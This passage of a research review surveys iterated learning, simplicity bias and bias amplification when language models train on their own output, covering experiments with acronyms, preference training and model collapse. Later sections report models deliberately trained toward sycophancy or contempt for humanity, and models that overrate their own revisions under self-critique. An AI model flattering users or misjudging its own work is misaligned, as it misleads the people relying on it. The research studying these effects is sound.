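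On the smaller of two training sets, plain CLIP averaged 30.3% over ten tests of compositionality. Adding the codebook raised the average to 31.2%, and the full method reached 34.4%. (The paper gives plain CLIP's average as 28.3%, but its ten listed scores average 30.3%.) Iterated learning contributed more than the codebook, unlike in most of the molecule experiments. But iterated learning without the codebook averaged only 28.0%, so it needed a restricted code, as it did on 3dShapes. Generations of 3,000 or 12,000 steps did worse than generations of 6,000, which fits the idea that the bottleneck should be neither too tight nor too wide.

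The improvement was less clear on SugarCrepe's swap test, where the wrong caption exchanges words or phrases, as in the girl and man example. After training on the smaller dataset, the full method scored 54.5%, slightly below the 54.9% for the codebook alone. After training on the larger one, it scored 62.9%, compared with 59.5% for the codebook alone. Zheng and colleagues also say that training can be unstable because each new language network starts with random weights.

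The tests may be too easy. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* added captions that change the wording but keep the meaning. CLIP did 14.9% worse on this data than on existing tests, and seven fine-tuned versions did up to 38.7% worse. Many of the tests Zheng and colleagues used check whether a model rejects wrong captions, so they would miss this weakness.

### Do networks learn simpler mappings faster?

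All these methods rely on regular codes being easier for networks to learn. In *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tested this directly with the 256 mappings of the four-object world. For each mapping, they trained a network from the same starting weights on its four object-message pairs. They measured learning time by the area under the loss curve, and simplicity by the number of bits needed to write the mapping as a compressed grammar.

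In the default setting, networks learned degenerate mappings fastest, and compositional mappings faster than holistic ones. The team then varied the input, loss function and training algorithm. Ren reports in the thesis that in all 12 settings with simple fully connected networks, mappings with longer descriptions tended to take longer to learn, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.69. Mappings with higher topological similarity tended to take less time, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.80.

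The pattern mostly did not hold in a small ResNet, a type of network common in image recognition. Only one of its four settings showed the expected correlation with description length (0.67). One showed no link, and the other two, which used the Adam training algorithm, showed negative correlations (−0.51 and −0.29), meaning that simpler mappings took longer to learn. Ren takes this as a hint that the bias also depends on the network and the training algorithm. This matters for SEM-IL, whose main image experiments used a larger ResNet.

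The correlations are also weaker evidence about compositionality than they seem, because most of the 256 mappings are ambiguous and the correlations largely reflect how quickly networks learn those. Networks learn the degenerate mappings quickly, which fits a finding in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) that networks begin by learning an answer that ignores the input, since that answer is already correct for a degenerate mapping.

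Ren explains the rest by how learning one example changes a network's predictions for others. When a network learns that the blue box is 00, its predictions for the blue circle and the red box also move towards 00, because each shares a feature with the blue box. These side effects only partly fit the compositional mapping, though Ren writes that they all do. The blue circle should be 01, so its second digit moves in the wrong direction.

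Compositional mappings still come out ahead of holistic ones in a more careful count. For a digit that stands for colour, the push from the object of the same colour helps and the push from the object of the same shape hurts, so the two roughly cancel. For a digit that stands for neither feature, both pushes hurt. In a degenerate mapping, every push helps. The order is therefore degenerate, then compositional, then holistic, as in the repeated-fitting model.

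### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

More recent work shows that a preference for simplicity can also make a network generalize badly. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. The description consists of a rule and the corrections to its predictions, and the corrections take more bits as the number of examples grows. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while a rule based on shape takes 1,100 bits to describe and 0.3 bits per example to correct. The colour rule gives the shorter total description below 5,000 examples, and the shape rule does above that.

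The researchers tested this with images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into small and large numbers. The digit's shape was the reliable clue. In one experiment, colour was an easier but unreliable clue, and networks relied on it until they had enough data to make learning the shapes worthwhile. In another, the images also carried small watermarks that predicted the label very well in training but required the network to memorize many patterns. Because the digit's shape was simpler to learn, networks used it at moderate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks only when they had more data. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

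In language models too, the training data determine whether simplicity bias favours grammatical rules based on sentence structure or on word order, according to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024).

The image experiments with SEM-IL could not reveal this problem, because the irrelevant factors varied at random and offered no shortcut. In the earlier example of cows on grass, a code for "grass" might be easier to pass on than a code for "cow", and the interaction phase would not remove the "grass" code as long as it worked on the training images. Marty and colleagues trained single networks, so their results don't show whether a chain of learners would strengthen such a shortcut.

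## Experiments with language models that learn from their own output

SEM-IL amplifies a bias that its designers wanted. Language models have many biases, most of which nobody has listed, and they often learn from text that they or similar models wrote. In the 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues used their Bayesian theory to predict the effects of this kind of learning and tested the predictions on several language models.

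### Treating a prompt as evidence

Their first two experiments leave the model's weights alone and rely on in-context learning, in which a prompt contains some worked examples and the model continues the pattern. Building on earlier work by Xie and colleagues, Ren and colleagues treat this as Bayesian inference. On this view, the model acts as if it had a prior over hidden hypotheses, h, updated it on the examples, and then averaged over the hypotheses to produce new data, d:

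P(d | examples) = Σ_h p(d | h) · P(h | examples).

Suppose h* is the hypothesis that generated the n examples in the prompt. The weight of another hypothesis h relative to h* is the ratio of their priors times exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood per example under h minus that under h*. If h fits the examples worse than h*, r is negative, so the relative weight of h shrinks towards zero as n grows. Sampling from the model then amounts to picking the most likely hypothesis and generating examples from it, which is the kind of learner Proposition 1 requires.

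However, as with m in the proof of Proposition 1, a large n also outweighs the prior, so the model mostly copies its predecessor. With only a few examples, the prior still matters, but the model mixes hypotheses and so behaves more like the learners whose chains merely reproduce their prior. Sampling at a low temperature brings it closer to picking a single hypothesis.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments break several assumptions of the proof. The proof assumes that the interaction phase eliminates unusable hypotheses completely, whereas the experiments give the model feedback or select among its examples. It also assumes that every learner has the same prior, but some runs alternate between models from different companies. Training that changes the weights usually stops before the model has fully learned its examples, so it isn't the strict Bayesian updating that the proof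 assumes. They argue that the general trends still hold.

### Guessing what switches on a light

In the first experiment, a model has to work out which of five objects switch on a light. A rule labels each object "on", "off" or "undetermined", so there are 3^5 = 243 possible rules. If the light stays off for B alone but comes on for A, B and C together, the model might guess that A is on, B is off and C is undetermined. It then invents new examples that follow its rule, which go into the next generation's prompt. The researchers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B, all of which are now old.

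Over the generations, uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero, faster at lower temperatures, so the chain settled on one rule. This doesn't show that the prior determines which rule, because the task needs at least one example and the researchers couldn't measure the prior without examples.

To get around this, they planted a bias by renaming the fifth object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. This hint is irrelevant to the light, but it makes the model more likely to label the screen "off". The bias became dominant faster with stronger versions of the hint, and it grew more easily when the examples gave weak evidence. With weak evidence, the probability of "screen: off" approached 1 for five of the six versions.

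Every generation's prompt repeated the hint. This fits the theory, in which each learner starts from the same prior, but a repeated instruction may affect a model differently from a weak preference learned in training.

Next, the researchers added an interaction phase. They started from eight examples that fitted two rules, which were identical except for the screen, and chose the rule with "screen: off" as the intended answer. The planted bias was therefore useful here. In one condition the model critiqued its own rule, and in another an outside program checked it. Both compared the rule with the original eight examples. The table shows the share of runs that ended at the intended rule:

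| Model | Copying alone | Self-critique | Outside checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, older version | 15% | 20% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 0% | 35% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10% | not tested | 30% |

Copying alone also lost information. Depending on the model, the final rules correctly predicted an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight original examples, compared with 6.5 to 7.7 with the outside checker.

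Self-critique halved Claude 3 Haiku's success rate compared with copying alone. Its final rules fitted the examples better (7.0 out of eight against 6.4), but only 60% of them had the screen off, down from 90%. All the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests 20 runs per condition, so the drop in success may be only from six runs to three. The outside checker's advantage is more convincing because it appears in all four models. Self-critique used the same original examples as the checker, so the checker probably did better because it was more accurate.

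### Inventing acronyms

Real text rarely comes with an explicit rule. In the second experiment, a model invents acronyms, such as "IL" for "infinite loop", in batches of 20, using the previous batch as examples. The researchers classed an acronym as common if it ranked among the 60,000 most frequent words in a corpus of American English, and as rare otherwise. They expected common acronyms to spread, because language models tend to be biased towards them.

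| Common words in the first batch | Final share, copying alone | Final share, filter for rare words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.8% | 21.9% |
| 20% | 93.5% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 92.5% | 45.0% |
| 40% | 97.5% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 96.3% | 50.0% |

Under copying alone, the share of common words rose above 90% in four of the five conditions. A filter that passed on only rare acronyms kept the share between 22% and 50%. According to the paper, the filter brought the share below its starting level, but this is true only in the 40% condition. The share ended where it began in the 50% condition and rose in the other three. The model kept producing common acronyms even when all its examples were rare ones.

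The rise under copying alone could be amplification, or the model could be returning to its usual output as the influence of the first batch fades. Telling these apart would require knowing how often the model produces common words when its prompt contains no examples.

Ren and colleagues also warn that filtering for one property can let another drift unnoticed. They point out that the average frequency rank of the acronyms changed although no filter targeted it directly. But frequency rank is what separates common words from rare ones, so it was bound to change as the mix of common and rare words changed. Their third experiment is a better example.

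### Repeated preference training

This experiment changes the model's weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In the on-policy version, the current model writes new answers in every round. Ren and colleagues applied the on-policy version to Llama 2 7B (2023). Another language model ranked the answers to each prompt by helpfulness, and the top answer became the preferred one and the bottom answer the rejected one.

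As training continued, GPT-4 more often rated the model's answers as better than those of its starting version, but the answers also kept getting longer. When the researchers told the judge to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness stayed high. A much stronger instruction to be brief made the answers significantly less helpful.

This shows that changing the filter can steer a self-training loop, but it tests the theory less directly. Language models often favour longer answers when they act as judges, so the judge may have been selecting for length. If so, the growth came from the interaction phase, whereas Proposition 1 is about growth from the learner's own prior.

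### Advice for self-training loops

Ren and colleagues advise anyone running such a loop to identify the model's biases, design a filter against the harmful ones, make the filter's feedback as accurate as possible, and stop before useful variety disappears. They also recommend starting with examples on which the model is confident and correct, since strong evidence slows the growth of a bias. They admit that some biases will stay hidden and grow anyway, and they leave open how to restrain them.

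*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) supports the advice about outside feedback. It reports that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini increasingly overrated their own work as they repeatedly critiqued and revised it, in tasks that included translation and mathematics. The models rated revisions as improvements when the work hadn't improved. Ren and colleagues note that more accurate outside feedback reduced this overrating in the study.

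### Model collapse and bias amplification

Much of the worry about self-training concerns model collapse, in which models trained on model-written text lose quality and variety over successive rounds. The term has several definitions, many of which involve losing rare forms. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) gives an example from machine translation. Systems translating "president" into French overused the masculine *président*, and the feminine plural *présidentes* vanished under repeated training.

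Bias amplification overlaps with this because a favoured form can crowd out a rare one, but a model could become more biased while still writing fluently. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) investigated this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and then on its own continuations of those articles for ten generations. A classifier labelled 53.7% of the generated articles as right-leaning after the first round of training, and the share peaked at 67.6% in generation 6. The quality of the text also declined.

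Keeping 10% of the real articles in each round largely prevented the collapse and left only 41.9% of the output right-leaning at generation 10. In a second setup, which started from centrist articles only, real articles again prevented collapse, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that preventing collapse doesn't necessarily prevent bias amplification. However, all the real articles in this setup were centrist, so the model was moving closer to its real training data. The result shows only the weaker claim that one-sided data can't correct a one-sided model.

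The distinction is clearer in their simulation. In each round, they fitted a distribution to 100,000 samples from the previous round's distribution, so very little was lost by chance. With ordinary fitting, the distribution stayed stable. When they also gave more weight to samples that were probable under the previous model, the distribution narrowed and drifted towards the original bias, which grew because each round applied it again.

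### A test of iterated learning at larger scale

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, used iterated learning to predict which parts of language collapse first. They trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for ten generations, with 50,000 passages in each. Every generation began again from the original pretrained model, so only the text passed from one to the next. The table gives their five predictions and the results for Llama 2 without a filter:

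| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Rare constructions disappear first | The rarest quarter kept 32% of its diversity, the most common quarter 88% |
| Word forms become more regular | Regularity of English verbs rose from 0.62 to 0.87 |
| Constructions that depend on context go before purely grammatical ones | They lasted 4.2 generations on average, against 8.7 |
| Compositionality rises, then falls | It went from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, then to 0.31 |
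| Word frequencies become narrower | The Zipf exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82 |

The last result is hard to interpret. The Zipf exponent measures how steeply frequency drops from common words to rare ones, so a lower exponent normally means a more even distribution. A lower exponent indicates narrowing only if the vocabulary also shrank.

Guo and colleagues consider the fourth prediction the critical one. They measure compositionality with a version of topological similarity, comparing differences in meaning with differences in grammatical form. They say that steady bias amplification, as in the 2024 paper, doesn't predict a rise and then a fall in compositionality. But a steady increase in simplicity could produce this pattern. In the four-object world, a chain that moved from holistic to compositional to degenerate mappings would get simpler at every step, while its compositionality rose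 and then fell. The repeated-fitting model predicts the same order.

Guo and colleagues also tested filters. A larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could recover its content, and the researchers kept the best 70%. Compositionality at generation 10 was 0.48 with this filter, compared with 0.33 when they kept a random 70%, which was about the same as with no filter. This supports Ren and colleagues' advice, because the benefit depended on how the filter chose passages. The filter was only a partial remedy, though, because the regularity of English verbs still rose to 0.71.

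### Traits that fade in newer models

The strongest evidence against a general tendency to amplify comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They trained Qwen3 and Llama 3 models to show one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. They then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output, usually restarting from the original model. They counted a run as amplification if the trait score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth cycle or later.

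When the models learned by imitating chat answers or documents, traits mostly persisted or faded. Only 12 of 270 document runs showed amplification. Amplification was also fragile, and in one case it occurred with 30 examples per cycle but not with 50. With hundreds of examples, traits could persist for 20 cycles without growing. When a trait did grow, the text usually became less coherent, and one "lucky" model ended up producing almost nothing but emojis.

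These results are evidence against the idea that any trait keeps growing once it enters a self-training loop, but they are compatible with Ren and colleagues' theory. The theory predicts that traits the original model already favours will grow, whereas Roe and colleagues added traits that the original model mostly lacked and returned to that model each cycle. Its prior should therefore weaken the trait. Many examples per cycle should counter this effect and keep the trait roughly constant, as they did in the experiments.

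With DPO, by contrast, traits grew reliably when each cycle continued from the previous model and rewarded that model's answers over the original model's. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, emotional tone grew the most, and misalignment grew only a little. Restarting from the original model each time mostly removed the effect. Document training without restarts showed no amplification, so continuing from the previous model wasn't enough by itself. The growth also depended on repeatedly rewarding whatever distinguished the newer answers from the older ones.

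Roe and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of preference-training rounds that build on one another. They worry about companies that keep updating a model on feedback from users who like flattery. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, by Wang, Cai and colleagues, describes another way users can affect later training rounds. A group that the model serves badly may use it less, and so contribute less data to the next round.

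A bias can also grow in a single round of training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 models on survey answers from pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in different proportions. On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the training answers came from one group, for example, the model would side with that group more than 70% of the time. The pattern remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities instead of counting only each model's top answer. The effect was weakest when training ended with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers, and reasoning before answering also reduced it.

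Liu and colleagues then tried to remove preferences that Llama 3.1 had already learned. Imitation training on a balanced set of answers restored equal agreement with both parties, no matter how biased the model was at the start. DPO on the same set left the model close to its original preference, and strongly biased models became balanced only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other party. For some models, no mixture of answers restored the balance when the training sequence included GRPO.
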